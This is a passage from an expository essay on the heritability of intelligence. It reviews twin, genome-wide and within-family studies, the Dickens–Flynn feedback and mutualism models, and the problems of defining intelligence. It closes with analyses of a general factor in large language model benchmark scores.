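In a 1996 review of twin and adoption evidence, Neisser and colleagues put the heritability of intelligence at about .45 in childhood and .75 by late adolescence. The share of variation they attributed to growing up in the same family fell from about .35 to almost nothing over the same ages. Claire Haworth and colleagues reported a similar rise in heritability among twins in 2010, from 41 per cent at age nine to 66 per cent at seventeen. Young identical twins who live in different homes also become more alike in IQ as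 they get older, according to PsyPost's *Groundbreaking study reveals the impact of genetics on IQ scores over time*.

One possible reason genes matter more as children gain experience is that a small genetic advantage in learning can add up over the years. Another is that older children have more say in what they read and whom they spend time with. Tests also measure older children more accurately.

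Trait theorists can explain the rise in heritability with age by saying that the trait's effects take time to appear. The mutualism simulation of van der Maas and colleagues would also produce this rise if genes affected the limits on people's capacities, because those limits matter little in young children.

### Identical twins who grew up apart

When identical twins grow up in unrelated homes, the correlation between their scores directly estimates heritability, so researchers don't need to compare them with fraternal twins. *Sources of human psychological differences* (1990) reports on the best-known study of this kind, which was done in Minnesota. More than 100 sets of twins or triplets who had been separated in infancy each spent a week taking psychological and physical tests. About 70 per cent of the variance in their IQs was associated with genetic differences, similar to the results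 of earlier, smaller studies.

Twins reared apart are rare, and not all of the published figures are trustworthy. Researchers dropped the British psychologist Cyril Burt's results from the literature in the 1970s on suspicion of fraud. Joseph (2022), in *A Reevaluation of the 1990 Minnesota Study of Twins Reared Apart*, counts five other studies and pointedly describes their pairs as ones that the investigators "regarded as" reared apart. This doubt about the separation is reasonable, because twins raised by two aunts in the same town, for example, still have related upbringings.

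The psychologists Jared Horvath and Katie Fabricant re-examined the published cases in 2025 to look at schooling. They found enough biographical detail on 87 pairs to judge how similar the twins' education had been. The more their schooling differed, the further apart their IQs were. ScienceAlert's *Identical Twins Can Have Significant IQ Differences, Shock Study Reveals* gives a gap of roughly 15 points for twins with very different schooling. That is close to the average gap of 16.9 points between strangers reported in Beautiful Minds' *Schooling impacts IQ*. Identical twins who grow up together typically differ by 6 points, and ordinary siblings by 12.

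If scores follow the usual bell curve, a correlation of *r* implies an average gap of 16.9 × √(1 − *r*) points. The Minnesota correlation of about .70 therefore implies a gap of about 9 points, whereas a gap of 15 points implies a correlation of only about .21.

However, only ten pairs had very different schooling. With so few pairs, chance alone could move the average gap by about seven points either way, so the true figure might be as low as 8, which is not unusual for twins raised apart. Schooling also wasn't randomly assigned, and some twins may have left early because they were struggling. Still, a large effect is plausible. Evidence from changes in school-leaving laws suggests that each extra year adds about two IQ points, so a five-year difference might account for ten.

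The result is consistent with the Minnesota estimate, because heritability depends on how much people's schooling varies, and most of the separated twins had fairly similar educations. If all of them had been like these ten pairs, the estimate would probably have been much lower. According to PsyPost's *Major IQ differences in identical twins linked to schooling*, Horvath and Fabricant want researchers to release anonymous data on each pair and to study individual pairs in depth instead of averaging over large groups.

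### Measuring the DNA itself

Twin studies infer genetic influence from how much relatives resemble each other, while genome-wide association studies look at DNA directly. Lee and Morris (2025) explain in *Three Promising Directions in the Study of Intelligence With Genetic Methods* that these studies test each of several million places in the genome to see whether people with different DNA there also differ in the trait. At a typical place, some people have one chemical letter and others have another, and each person carries zero, one or two copies of a given version.

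For intelligence, even the largest effects of common variants are minute. Each explains less than 0.05 per cent of the variance, equivalent to a standard deviation of about a third of an IQ point. Researchers therefore add up many variants in a polygenic score:

polygenic score = sum of (estimated effect of each variant × number of copies)

If three variants have estimated effects of 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1 IQ points per copy, a boy with two copies of the first, one of the second and none of the third has a polygenic score of (2 × 0.3) − 0.2, or 0.4. Real scores often include a million variants or more.

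van den Berg, Malawsky and colleagues (2026), in *Imputation of fluid intelligence scores reduces ascertainment bias and increases power*, carried out the largest study of common variants and intelligence so far. Most of their data came from UK Biobank, a project that recruited half a million British adults aged 40 to 69. About 38 per cent of those they studied had never taken its short reasoning test, so the researchers estimated the missing scores from 82 other facts about each person. With another set of studies added, they had 490,700 people and found 620 separate places in the genome where DNA was related to intelligence. The estimated scores were rough, though, correlating only .46 with real ones in a check, and they probably brought in some influence from social circumstances.

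Researchers can also estimate the total contribution of common variants without knowing which ones matter. In effect, they test whether unrelated people with slightly more similar DNA also have slightly more similar scores. Van den Berg and colleagues estimated this contribution, called SNP heritability, at .23 for people who took the Biobank test at their first visit.

### An adult polygenic score in growing children

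A person's polygenic score stays the same from conception, so researchers can take a score developed in adults, apply it to children and see when it begins to predict their abilities. They have done this with more than 10,000 twins born in England and Wales between 1994 and 1996, using a score that combined variants related to intelligence with variants related to years of education. The score predicted almost nothing at age two, but its predictions improved through childhood, and by 25 it accounted for about 12 per cent of the variance in general ability.

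Explaining 12 per cent of the variance in IQ is a lot for a prediction from DNA, but it is of little use for judging an individual. Among people with the same polygenic score, the standard deviation of IQ would be about 14 points, compared with 15 in the whole population. The 19 twins whose polygenic scores were more than three standard deviations above average had IQs of only about 110 in middle childhood.

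The rise in predictive accuracy with age fits the rise in heritability, but it also reflects the weak correlation between intelligence at two and at 25, which was only .11 in these twins. No measure that predicts adult intelligence well could have predicted the toddlers' intelligence accurately. The weights also came from adults, and some variants may affect adults more than children.

The score also probably reflected more than *g*. It correlated .97 with the score for education alone, and people stay in education for many reasons, including persistence and money. It predicted verbal ability at age 25 better than non-verbal ability.

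### Comparing brothers and sisters

A genetic variant can be associated with high test scores without improving anyone's thinking. It might be more common in a prosperous region with good schools, or it might affect parents, who then provide a different home. Comparing people within families removes much of this problem, because chance determines which of a parent's two copies a child inherits. This is sometimes called the "Mendelian lottery", a term used in King's College London's *What do polygenic scores really predict*.

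*Polygenic score prediction within and between sibling pairs* describes a simple way to use the chance differences in the genes siblings inherit. Researchers subtract one fraternal twin's polygenic score from the other's and check how well this difference predicts the difference in their test results. Anything that affects both twins equally, such as family income, cancels out.

Tan, Jayashankar and colleagues (2025), in *Family-GWAS reveals effects of environment and mating on genetic associations*, used the DNA of parents, some of it reconstructed from their children's DNA. The genetic variants that a parent did not pass on make a good control. Because the child did not inherit them, any link between them and the child's score must come from something else, such as the home, the family's ancestry or the way couples pair off.

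Tan and colleagues found that the SNP heritability of years of education fell from about 14 per cent in the population to about 7 per cent when they counted only the effects of a person's own DNA. For performance on cognitive tests, it was about 19 per cent either way. An earlier study by Laurence Howe and colleagues had reported a drop from 24 to 14 per cent for cognitive performance, but its estimates were less precise. Like Tan and colleagues, van den Berg and colleagues found little difference for the Biobank test, with 21 per cent within families and 23 per cent in the population.

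This is good evidence that common variants have real effects on test performance, but it has limitations. Biobank volunteers who took the test were better educated than those who did not, and such selection can shrink the population estimate and hide any inflation in it. Earlier research with the British twins also found that differences between families contributed substantially to predictions of cognitive ability.

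School results seem more vulnerable to such differences. *Family genetic designs in MoBa provide insights into health and functioning* reports 26 variants related to educational achievement in Norway, but only one still passed the strict statistical threshold after the researchers accounted for the parents' DNA. Part of that loss comes from reduced precision. The margins of error grew by 37 per cent, so a variant that had barely passed at first would now fail even if its estimated effect had not changed. For height, few people would expect schools or social class to produce most of the result, yet the number of variants fell from 98 to 5.

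### Why twin estimates are higher

Twin studies can give much higher heritability estimates than genome-wide studies. Astral Codex Ten's *Missing Heritability* quotes an example from the geneticist Sasha Gusev in which the heritability of teachers' ratings of attention problems was 69 per cent in twins and 5 per cent in a genome-wide study. The gap for intelligence is smaller but still large.

| Evidence | What was measured | Heritability |
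|---|---|---|
| Twins and siblings | General intelligence | .60 to .80 |
| Relatives in UK Biobank (Wainschtein and colleagues) | Short reasoning test | .41 |
| Whole genomes in UK Biobank (Wainschtein and colleagues) | Short reasoning test | .33 |
| Common variants in UK Biobank (van den Berg and colleagues) | Short reasoning test | .23 |
| Common variants, within families (Tan and colleagues) | Cognitive performance | .19 |

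Part of the difference comes from rare variants, which most genome-wide studies miss. Wainschtein, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation and mapping of the missing heritability of human phenotypes*, read nearly the whole genome of 347,630 people, including variants found in only one of every several thousand copies of the genome. This raised the estimate for the reasoning test to .33. Comparing relatives in the same project gave .41, a gap small enough to be chance. The researchers also had to correct for where people were born, because fine geographical differences within Britain had inflated their first estimate.

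The short test accounts for more of the gap. It has 13 questions, and people who take it twice get scores that correlate only about .6. If the other 40 per cent of the variance is error, genetic differences cannot explain it. Dividing .33 by .6 gives a heritability of .55 for whatever the test measures reliably, which is close to the lower twin estimates. However, what it measures reliably is not quite *g*, because the test correlates only about .55 with general ability measured by longer and better tests.

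The remaining difference between the twin and DNA estimates may come from the twin method. Identical twins may have more similar surroundings than the formula assumes. They also share every combination of genes, whereas these DNA estimates only add up the separate effects of genetic variants. The samples differ too, since Biobank volunteers were middle-aged or older and better off than average.

According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Good News Is That One Side Has Definitively Won*, both sides of the missing heritability debate think the whole-genome study settled it, but they disagree about the answer. One side can point out that, across 34 traits, measured DNA captured 88 per cent of the heritability estimated from relatives, while the other can point to how low the estimates were. In The Infinitesimal's *The missing heritability question is now (mostly) answered*, Gusev notes that three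 methods put the average across traits at only about 30 per cent, and argues that studies of relatives mix genetic influence with an unknown amount of shared environment. For intelligence, the evidence rules out a heritability near zero but doesn't justify much confidence in a figure as high as .80.

### The same genes in different tests

Heritability alone is weak evidence about whether intelligence is one trait, because vocabulary and pattern-puzzle scores could each be highly heritable but depend on completely different genes. The genetic correlation is more useful because it measures how far the genetic variants associated with better scores on one test are also associated with better scores on another.

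In 2021, Javier de la Fuente and colleagues inferred a general genetic factor from UK Biobank data. They used seven mostly non-verbal tests, including pattern puzzles and measures of memory and reaction time. This genetic *g* summarises what the genetic influences on the tests have in common, much as ordinary *g* summarises what the test scores have in common.

*The Genetic Specificity of Cognitive Tests After Controlling for General Cognitive Ability* (Procopio, Keser and colleagues, 2025) combined the seven Biobank tests with five reading and language tests that other researchers had given to children and young adults. The genetic correlations among the 12 tests averaged .45. The average was .59 among the Biobank tests, .84 among the language tests, and .32 between the two sets. The lower correlation between sets may be partly due to age, since the people who took the language tests were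 mostly in late childhood and the Biobank participants were in middle age or older.

On average, genetic *g* accounted for 47 per cent of the genetic variance in a test, and the other 53 per cent was specific to that test. The split varied widely between tests. The Biobank reasoning test had a loading of .92 on genetic *g*, which therefore accounted for about 85 per cent of the test's genetic variance. Reaction time had a loading of .26, so 93 per cent of its genetic variance was specific to it.

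Procopio and colleagues then removed genetic *g* from each test. The average SNP heritability fell only from .16 to .13, and they take this as a sign that specific abilities have substantial genetic influences of their own. That conclusion seems right, but the small drop is hard to reconcile with the split of 47 and 53 per cent. If *g* accounted for about half of the genetic variance, removing it should have lowered the average to about .08. The corrected heritabilities may therefore not be on the same scale as the originals, and the split is more reliable.

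After the correction, the genetic correlations averaged −.07, roughly what one would expect after removing a factor that accounts for as much of the shared variance as possible. The individual correlations are more informative. The correlation between the reasoning test and a task of joining numbers and letters in alternating order fell from .75 to −.62, but that task still correlated .66 with matching symbols to digits, perhaps because both reward speed. If a single genetic factor had explained everything the tests share, all these correlations would have been near zero. Procopio and colleagues acknowledge that the single-factor model fitted poorly, and they used it only to separate general from specific influences.

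### One trait, or genes that act on linked capacities

A trait theorist would expect shared genetic influence. If a variant improves a single property of the brain that helps with every test, it should go with better scores on all of them. Its effects should also be larger on tests with higher *g* loadings, so a variant that raises *g* should help more with the reasoning test than with reaction time. The specific genetic variance is also compatible with a single trait, since Spearman's own theory gave every test a specific part, which genes could affect too.

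But genes that act on separate capacities can produce the same pattern. Suppose that people's limits in the mutualism simulation differ only because of genes, and that different genes affect each of the 16 capacities. The capacities would still become correlated, and that correlation would be entirely genetic. A genome-wide study would find a strong genetic *g*, even though no gene acted directly on more than one capacity.

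For example, if a single variant raises the limit for memory by .10, memory ends up .114 higher and each of the other fifteen capacities .019 higher. Those fifteen gains add up to .286, which is more than two thirds of the variant's effect on the total score, even though the variant directly affects only memory.

Thomson's bonds model gives a similar result without any growth. If a genetic variant improves a small process used in both vocabulary tests and pattern puzzles, it will be associated with better scores on both. A genetic correlation shows that the same variants matter for two tests, but not how they affect the scores.

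Studies of rare variants suggest that genes affect intelligence by many routes. In *Analysis of rare coding variants in schizophrenia-associated genes and generalised cognition*, Fenner, Holmans and colleagues (2026) studied 76,783 people without schizophrenia, autism or intellectual disability. People with rare damage to genes that usually tolerate very little damage had lower *g* on average. Van den Berg and colleagues identified 26 genes in which rare damage was associated with lower scores, sometimes by as much as a standard deviation. One of these genes is involved in passing signals between brain cells, and another belongs to a family that controls how cells pack their DNA.

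Damage to any of these genes might impair a property of the whole brain, such as plasticity, and so lower performance on everything. The lower performance would then have a common cause, though one with many biological origins. Alternatively, the damage might impair only a few capacities, which then hold back the rest.

The two explanations predict different patterns of development. If a variant acts on a single trait, its effects on different abilities should be proportional to their loadings on that trait from the start. If it acts on one capacity that helps others, its effect should appear in that capacity first and spread to the others as the child grows. Testing this would require following the same variants, or polygenic scores for particular abilities, through childhood with equally reliable tests of each ability. A score built to predict adult *g* would be less suitable because it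 already combines the effects on different abilities.

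## Why separating inherited from developed intelligence needs a definition

Twin and genome studies estimate how heritable particular test scores are, but most people who ask about inheritance want to know about intelligence itself. Researchers can't divide up its causes until they define it, however much data they have. A farmer who asks how much of the difference between two harvests came from the seed and how much from the weather has the same problem. The answer depends on whether "harvest" means tonnes of grain or the money the grain brings in, because a drought that reduces the tonnage may raise prices enough to increase the income.

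"Intelligence" is ambiguous in a similar way. It can mean a potential or a present ability, and there are many ways to add up someone's present abilities.

### A potential that nobody can observe

Hebb (1949), in *The Organization of Behavior*, pointed out that nobody directly observes either Intelligence A, the inborn potential, or Intelligence B, the developed ability. B can be inferred fairly directly from what people do in many situations, but A can be inferred only much less directly, because everyone who takes a test has a brain that has already learned. Testing people earlier does not solve this, because even a seven-month-old has spent seven months looking and listening.

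Polygenic scores also depend on development, even though DNA is there before any learning. Their weights are estimated from data on people who have already grown up and been to school, and the best weights might be different for people with a different education.

Hebb thought that much of the quarrel over inheritance came from confusing A with B. He described a tempting argument: if IQ depended much on learning, it would go up and down easily, and since it doesn't, it must be hereditary. The argument assumes that people can always forget what they have learned, and that learning helps only with the task in hand. Hebb suspected that early learning is permanent and widely useful. One of his patients had an IQ of 160 after surgeons removed a prefrontal lobe, whereas large injuries in infancy seemed to stop children from ever developing a good vocabulary. (He admitted a possible flaw, which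 was that the known infant cases might mostly involve the brain's speech areas.)

He also blinded seven rats in infancy and seven as adults. The two groups learned to find food about equally well, so early sight made no lasting difference to that task. But as Brown recounts, growing up in a home instead of a laboratory cage affected how well rats solved maze problems. A stable ability can therefore come partly from experience, so the stability of adult IQ is not evidence that IQ measures A.

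### One population, three heritabilities

Giving up on A and asking only about present ability still requires deciding how to combine different capacities. Imagine a population in which people differ in two capacities, remembering lists and rotating shapes in the mind. The two are unrelated, and so are the genes and experiences that affect them. Each has a variance of 100. Genetic differences account for 70 of that variance in memory and 30 in rotation, so the heritabilities are .7 and .3.

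A tester now combines them into one score. Multiplying a score by 3 multiplies its variance by 3 squared, or 9, so the weights matter a good deal:

| Weights (memory : rotation) | Genetic variance of the total | Whole variance of the total | Heritability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 70 + 30 = 100 | 200 | .50 |
| 3 : 1 | 630 + 30 = 660 | 1,000 | .66 |
| 1 : 3 | 70 + 270 = 340 | 1,000 | .34 |

The rows describe the same people with the same genes. All three figures are correct answers to how heritable intelligence is in this population, because each uses a different definition of "intelligence."

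If a single property causes the scores, the right weights are the ones that estimate that property best. The tester is free to choose the weights only if *g* is an index, and then somebody has to decide what the index is for. The old dispute about what *g* is therefore has to be resolved before the question about inheritance, and a heritability estimate cannot resolve it.

### When causes multiply

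Adding up variances also assumes that the causes combine by addition. Suppose instead that ability is learning rate times experience. A child with a rate of 1 and an experience of 1 has an ability of 1. Doubling both raises it to 4, a gain of 3. If we double the learning rate first, ability rises from 1 to 2, and doubling experience then raises it from 2 to 4, so we credit 1 point to learning rate and 2 to experience. If we double experience first, the credits are reversed, and neither order is more correct.

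The geneticist Richard Lewontin illustrated this point in 1974 with the example of two men building a wall. We can count each man's bricks if both lay them, but if one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall each man built.

Researchers who study variance ask only why children differ, and Lewontin argued that their answer holds only for the mixture of genes and environments they studied. Suppose a child's ability equals learning rate multiplied by experience. If every child has an experience of 1, children with learning rates of 1 and 2 reach abilities of 1 and 2. If everyone's experience doubles, they reach 2 and 4. The gap between them also doubles, which makes the genetic variance four times as large.

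Counting doublings instead of points solves the puzzle about credit, because each cause then contributes one doubling, whichever comes first. But this means deciding that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 2 to 4, which is a decision about what "more intelligence" means. The IQ scale doesn't help with that decision, because it only ranks people against one another.

### When surroundings follow genes

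Even where causes add up, genes can work through surroundings. In 1995, the philosopher Ned Block gave the example of a society where only women wear earrings. Wearing them is highly heritable there, since people's chromosomes predict very well who does. Yet no gene directly causes people to wear them, and a change of fashion could bring the heritability close to zero. Serpico lists Block among critics who think that we can learn nothing from heritability figures alone about how genes influence a trait.

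Flynn and Dickens (2001), in *Heritability Estimates Versus Large Environmental Effects*, used a related idea to explain a paradox. If genes account for 75 per cent of the variance in IQ, everything else accounts for 25 per cent, or about 56 of a total variance of 225, which gives a standard deviation of 7.5 points. To raise average scores by 20 points in a generation, the environment would have to improve by 2.7 of these standard deviations, to a level that fewer than one person in 200 had enjoyed before. Arthur Jensen had used a similar calculation in 1973 to argue that the environment could not plausibly explain the whole 15-point gap between the average scores of white and black Americans. When James Flynn applied it to generations, it ruled out an environmental gain in scores that had plainly happened.

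Flynn and the economist William Dickens proposed feedback as the answer. A girl who is slightly taller and quicker than her classmates enjoys basketball more, so she plays more and gets better. She may then make the school team and get a coach, which makes her better still. Similarly, a boy who finds school a little easier than others do may read more and end up in a harder class.

Dickens (2007), in *What is g?*, gives equations for the process. For one ability, in points above or below average, they come down to this:

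- ability = direct effect of genes + effect of surroundings
- effect of surroundings = *f* × ability + outside influences

Here *f* is the strength of the feedback. Putting the second line into the first gives

ability = (direct effect of genes + outside influences) ÷ (1 − *f*)

If *f* is .8 (a made-up figure), a direct genetic advantage of 3 points grows to 3 ÷ .2, or 15, because the 3 points lead to surroundings worth another 2.4, which lead to 1.9 more, and so on. A lasting outside influence of 3 points also grows to 15, but one that lasts only one round adds 3 points at first, then 2.4, then 1.9, and fades away. Genes last a lifetime, while the influence of a good teacher or a keen neighbour usually doesn't, so within a generation the feedback mostly amplifies genetic advantages. Changes that affect a whole society can last as long as genes do. They also spread, because people who improve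 raise the standard that everyone around them has to meet.

Identical twins who grow up apart would both get the 15 points, and a twin study would attribute all of them to genes. It would also be accurate to say that 12 of the 15 came from books, lessons and company. If a school gave every child the same lessons and reading, and home life did not make up the difference, the advantage would shrink to 3 points. Someone who took heritability as a measure of genes' direct effect would not expect that. Dickens wrote in Scientific American that heritability is not much use for thinking about the direct impact of genes on IQ.

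### Objections to the feedback model

Some critics questioned whether surroundings that people's genes lead them to should count as environmental. Dickens (2009), in *A Response to Recent Critics of Dickens and Flynn (2001)*, answers that, whatever these surroundings are called, the process that enlarges genetic differences should also enlarge outside influences, and researchers can test whether it does.

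Jensen and J. Philippe Rushton objected that there was no evidence of a large link between genes and surroundings, or of one that grows with age. Dickens replies that the rise in heritability with age is such evidence, and that Jensen himself had explained the rise this way. That is a fair point against Jensen, but it only weakly supports the model, because Dickens and Flynn designed the model partly to explain that rise. An adoption study cited by van der Maas and colleagues gives better support. It put the heritability of a standard rating of children's home surroundings at about 40 per cent, which suggests that surroundings depend on genes to some extent, but it doesn't show that the feedback is strong enough to multiply small advantages several times over.

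Dickens thought the best argument against the model was that height and several other traits had risen along with IQ, which might point to a common biological cause. He replied that Americans stopped getting taller in about 1952, while their IQ scores kept rising.

### A heritable *g* with no gene for it

Dickens later extended the 2001 model from a single ability to many, each with its own genes and its own outside influences. People who are good at any of them spend more time in demanding surroundings, such as a selective college, which exercise all the abilities at once. Similarly, in basketball, one player gets into the team because of her height and another because of her aim, but both then practise dribbling, passing and shooting. Tests of basketball skills would correlate, and a general factor of basketball ability would appear. This factor could be highly heritable, but a scientist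 looking for its single physical cause would find only modest correlations with traits such as height and speed.

If a person's surroundings exercise every ability equally, each ability ends up as its own starting advantage plus a fixed share of the sum of all that person's starting advantages. The mutualism simulation gave a formula of the same form. With sixteen abilities and a share of .2, the correlation between any two is again .51. In mutualism the capacities help each other inside the child, whereas here the help comes through schools, jobs and other people.

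In the model, a group that society keeps out of demanding schools and jobs falls furthest behind on the tests with the highest loadings on *g*, which under some conditions are also the most heritable tests. This gap is entirely environmental, although Jensen and others had taken the same pattern as a sign that a gap between groups is partly genetic. The model also implies that the uneven gains of the Flynn effect could be real improvements without being gains in *g*. Similarly, if basketball matches became twice as long, players would work mainly on endurance and become better players, even though their skills would not improve in proportion to the loadings.

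Van der Maas and colleagues put genes into the mutualism model through the limits on each capacity:

*K* = *cG* + (1 − *c*)*E*

*K* is the limit, *G* the genetic influence on it, *E* the environmental influence and *c* a weight between 0 and 1. The influences on different capacities are unrelated, so no gene affects two limits. *G* and *E* vary equally, and the paper states that the heritability is then *c*². This is a slip. The genetic variance is *c*² and the environmental variance is (1 − *c*)², so the heritability is

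*c*² ÷ (*c*² + (1 − *c*)²)

When *c* is .7, the heritability is .49 ÷ .58, or .84, not .49. For the heritability to equal *c*², the weights would have to be *c* and √(1 − *c*²), since their squares add up to 1. The second weight would then be .71. In a later paper, van der Maas and colleagues repeat the weights *c* and 1 − *c*, and acknowledge that the formula leaves out interactions between genes and environment.

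The slip does not affect the main conclusion that *g* can be heritable without a gene for it. If every limit has a heritability of .6, then every adult capacity and *g* itself also have a heritability of .6.

It is also hard to say what a heritability describes in the model, because each adult ability depends on the limits of other abilities as well as its own. Suppose the limit for memory has a heritability of .3 and the other fifteen limits have heritabilities of .7. In the version with equal weights of .05, memory's own limit contributes 1.44 to the variance of adult memory, and the other limits contribute .60. The heritability of adult memory is then (1.44 × .3 + .60 × .7) ÷ 2.04, or .42. Part of the heritability of memory estimated in a twin study would therefore come from genes that never acted on memory directly.

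Jensen reported that tests with higher loadings on *g* tend to be more heritable, which is difficult for this account to explain. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce this pattern only by letting the genetic influences on different limits correlate slightly, and they concede that adding such correlations undermines the idea behind the model. The correlations can be below .10, but they still partly reintroduce a common cause.

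### The more cultural tests are more heritable

Jensen proposed that *g* is highly heritable and that complex tests depend on it most. If so, scores on hard reasoning puzzles should be among the most heritable. Scores on knowledge tests should be no more heritable than those, because they also depend on differences in schooling.

Kan, Wicherts and colleagues (2013) checked this in *On the Nature and Nurture of Intelligence and Specific Cognitive Abilities*, using 23 twin studies of 7,852 people. They measured how much each part of the widely used Wechsler tests depends on culture by the share of questions that translators had to change when adapting the adult test for 13 countries. That share was 35 per cent for vocabulary, 22 per cent for general information, 1 per cent for copying patterns with blocks and zero for repeating digits.

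The more a test depended on culture, the more of its variance it shared with *g*, with a correlation above .80 for both adults and children. Among adults, tests that depended more on culture also tended to be more heritable, with a correlation of .40. Among children, that correlation was .30, which could easily be due to chance. In the one study that followed the same people, the heritability of verbal IQ rose from .46 in childhood to .84 in early adulthood, while the heritability of non-verbal IQ rose only from .64 to .74.

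Feedback would explain this well. Societies reward knowledge and offer more of it to people who already do well, so genetic advantages can grow more in vocabulary than in repeating digits. Kan and colleagues favour this explanation, but they could not test it against others. Perhaps most people get similar opportunities to learn words, which would leave less environmental variance. A *g* theorist could also say that working out the meanings of thousands of words over a lifetime takes more reasoning than any puzzle. The evidence is also thin, since the correlation for adults rests on eleven subtests and four studies. Still, the finding is a good reason not to treat "heritable" and "independent of culture" as the same thing.

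### The case for measuring first

Many geneticists would find the demand for a definition excessive. As Serpico explains, they developed heritability to study how populations respond to selection. A breeder can use it to raise milk yields without a theory of how cows make milk. Geneticists likewise study the heritability of height without defining its essence, and many of them treat IQ as the same kind of quantity. On this view, they need only a measure that ranks people consistently. IQ tests do this well, and their scores predict school results and health, so the scores are worth explaining even if we don't call them intelligence.

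This argument is right that nobody needs to define intelligence to estimate the heritability of a total score on a particular test. But measuring milk yield or height doesn't require anyone to choose weights. Milk is measured in litres, and a tape measure counts leg and trunk length equally. A breeder who wants "a good cow" has to decide how much milk, fertility and health should each count, and the heritability of a cow's overall quality will depend on that decision.

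A defender of *g* can answer that the choice hardly matters for intelligence. The example with three heritabilities used two unrelated capacities, but real mental tests all correlate, and long, varied batteries give nearly the same *g*. This is the best reply to the example, because two factors that correlate perfectly must have the same heritability.

But the agreement is not always perfect, and two scores that correlate at .95 can still differ considerably in heritability. Suppose both scores depend on the same genetic influence and the same environmental influence, but in different proportions, so that one has a heritability of .50 and the other .80. Their correlation is √(.5 × .8) + √(.5 × .2), or about .95. This is an extreme case, because real batteries probably differ in more haphazard ways that would change the heritability much less. But it shows that agreement between batteries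 does not by itself guarantee a single heritability figure. Even a perfectly stable *g* could be the product of feedback, so its stability would not show that its heritability reflects a direct effect of genes.

The other reply is that interactions may be rare or small. *The Problem of Genotype-Environment Correlation in the Estimation of Heritability* (1976) argues that theory alone cannot settle whether a model that simply adds the effects of genes and environment is good enough. It sensibly recommends starting with the simplest model and checking whether it fits. An additive model can fit well even when the effects multiply. If ability is again learning rate times experience, and the four combinations of 1 and 2 are equally common, the abilities are 1, 2, 2 and 4. Learning rate and experience each account for 47 per cent of the variance, and their interaction for only 5 per cent.

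The adding model therefore predicts scores in this population quite accurately, even though neither cause would produce any ability without the other. A small interaction helps researchers describe the differences among people as they are now. It does not mean that genes and experience work separately, or that the same percentages would hold if children had much more or much less schooling.

### What a score alone can answer

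Scientists can run a twin study without fully defining intelligence, but they need a partial definition before they can use the result to draw conclusions about anything other than the test score.

| Question | Is a score enough? | What else researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| How heritable is this score in this population? | Yes | A sound method for separating genes from shared surroundings |
| Does an extra year of school raise this score? | Yes | A fair comparison group |
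| How heritable is intelligence? | No | Evidence of a common cause, or an agreed set of weights |
| How much do genes do directly, and how much through surroundings? | No | Measures of people's surroundings as they grow up |
| What would happen to the differences if schools changed? | No | Evidence on how people with different genes respond to different schooling |
| Do genes act on one trait or on many capacities? | No | Separate measures of each capacity through childhood |
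| How much of one girl's ability did she inherit? | No | If the causes multiply, nothing would help, because there is no such share |

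## What tests of AI systems add

A large language model is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text and can then answer questions and solve problems. Like the simpler networks that psychologists build, it gets its abilities from changes in the strengths of its connections. Developers can train a model again on more text, or train a bigger version on the same text, and see how its abilities change. Nobody can repeat a child's upbringing with different schools to make a similar comparison. Developers test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, and publish the scores. Some researchers have treated the models as test-takers and the benchmarks as mental tests, and looked for a general factor.

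### Twelve tests for 591 models

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, started with test scores for 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Many were near-copies of one another, so the researchers kept only 591. The twelve tests covered common sense, mathematics, reading, and knowledge of subjects such as law and medicine.

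All the correlations between tests were positive, and they averaged .73, compared with .45 to .50 for people. A general factor accounted for 66 per cent of the variance. The mathematics test that included algebra and statistics had the highest loading, .96.

The correlations are higher than in people partly because models are easier to measure. Models don't get tired, so one of the tests could have 10,042 questions. The tests' typical reliability was .97, whereas Ilić and Gignac estimate that the parts of a standard adult IQ test have reliabilities of about .75 to .80 in practice. Correcting for measurement error raises the average correlation to about .75 for models and .61 for people, which removes a little under half the gap. The tests were also less varied than a full IQ battery, with none for spatial ability, memory span or speed.

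Larger models tended to do better. The number of parameters (the values, such as connection strengths, that training adjusts) correlated .54 with the general factor. Scores rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more slowly after that. Size is therefore a candidate for the "golden" setting that Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith looked for, which would improve a network's performance on any task. But Ilić and Gignac lacked data on how much text most of the models had learned from, so they could not separate the effect of size from that of training.

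Ilić and Gignac called the factor "artificial general ability" because they were unsure whether it was intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai had argued that language models may show only achievement, since intelligence tests need new problems and the models have already learned from so much text. On that view, a model is like Ruth, who had practised number puzzles for a year. Ilić and Gignac reply that developers know they should not train models on the benchmark questions, but accept that models often fail to apply what they have learned to new cases.

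### Newer models and their release dates

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer asked whether the general factor changes as developers find new ways to build models. He collected scores for 39 models, released between 2019 and 2025, on 14 benchmarks, but 58 per cent of the scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete scores on five benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. One principal component explained 90 per cent of the variance.

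Much of this could come from the way companies develop models. Newer models are better at almost everything, so combining models from several years is like testing five-year-olds together with adults. Every score would rise with age, and the tests would correlate strongly even if the abilities were unrelated among people of the same age. Models also learn from overlapping internet text, and developers try to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the component's share fell from 90 to 77 per cent, but this adjustment doesn't remove the effects of shared training text or of developers targeting benchmarks.

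He also compared models from different periods on four of the benchmarks:

| Release period | Models | Share of the first component |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, arrived in the last period. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialised. The 64 per cent is hardly evidence of this, because even random scores for four models on four benchmarks would give the first component about 60 per cent on average. He acknowledges that four models are too few for a statistical test. The fall in the share from 92 to 77 per cent between the first two periods, measured on all five benchmarks, is better evidence, but it still rests on only seven models in each period.

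Krakauer then removed the general component from the scores of the 19 models. Seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, and the average correlation was −.24. He concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the average is not evidence of such a trade-off. The five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the component, so what remains of each model's five scores must add up to roughly zero. A model that is above zero on one benchmark has to be below zero on others, and this alone produces an average correlation of about −.25.

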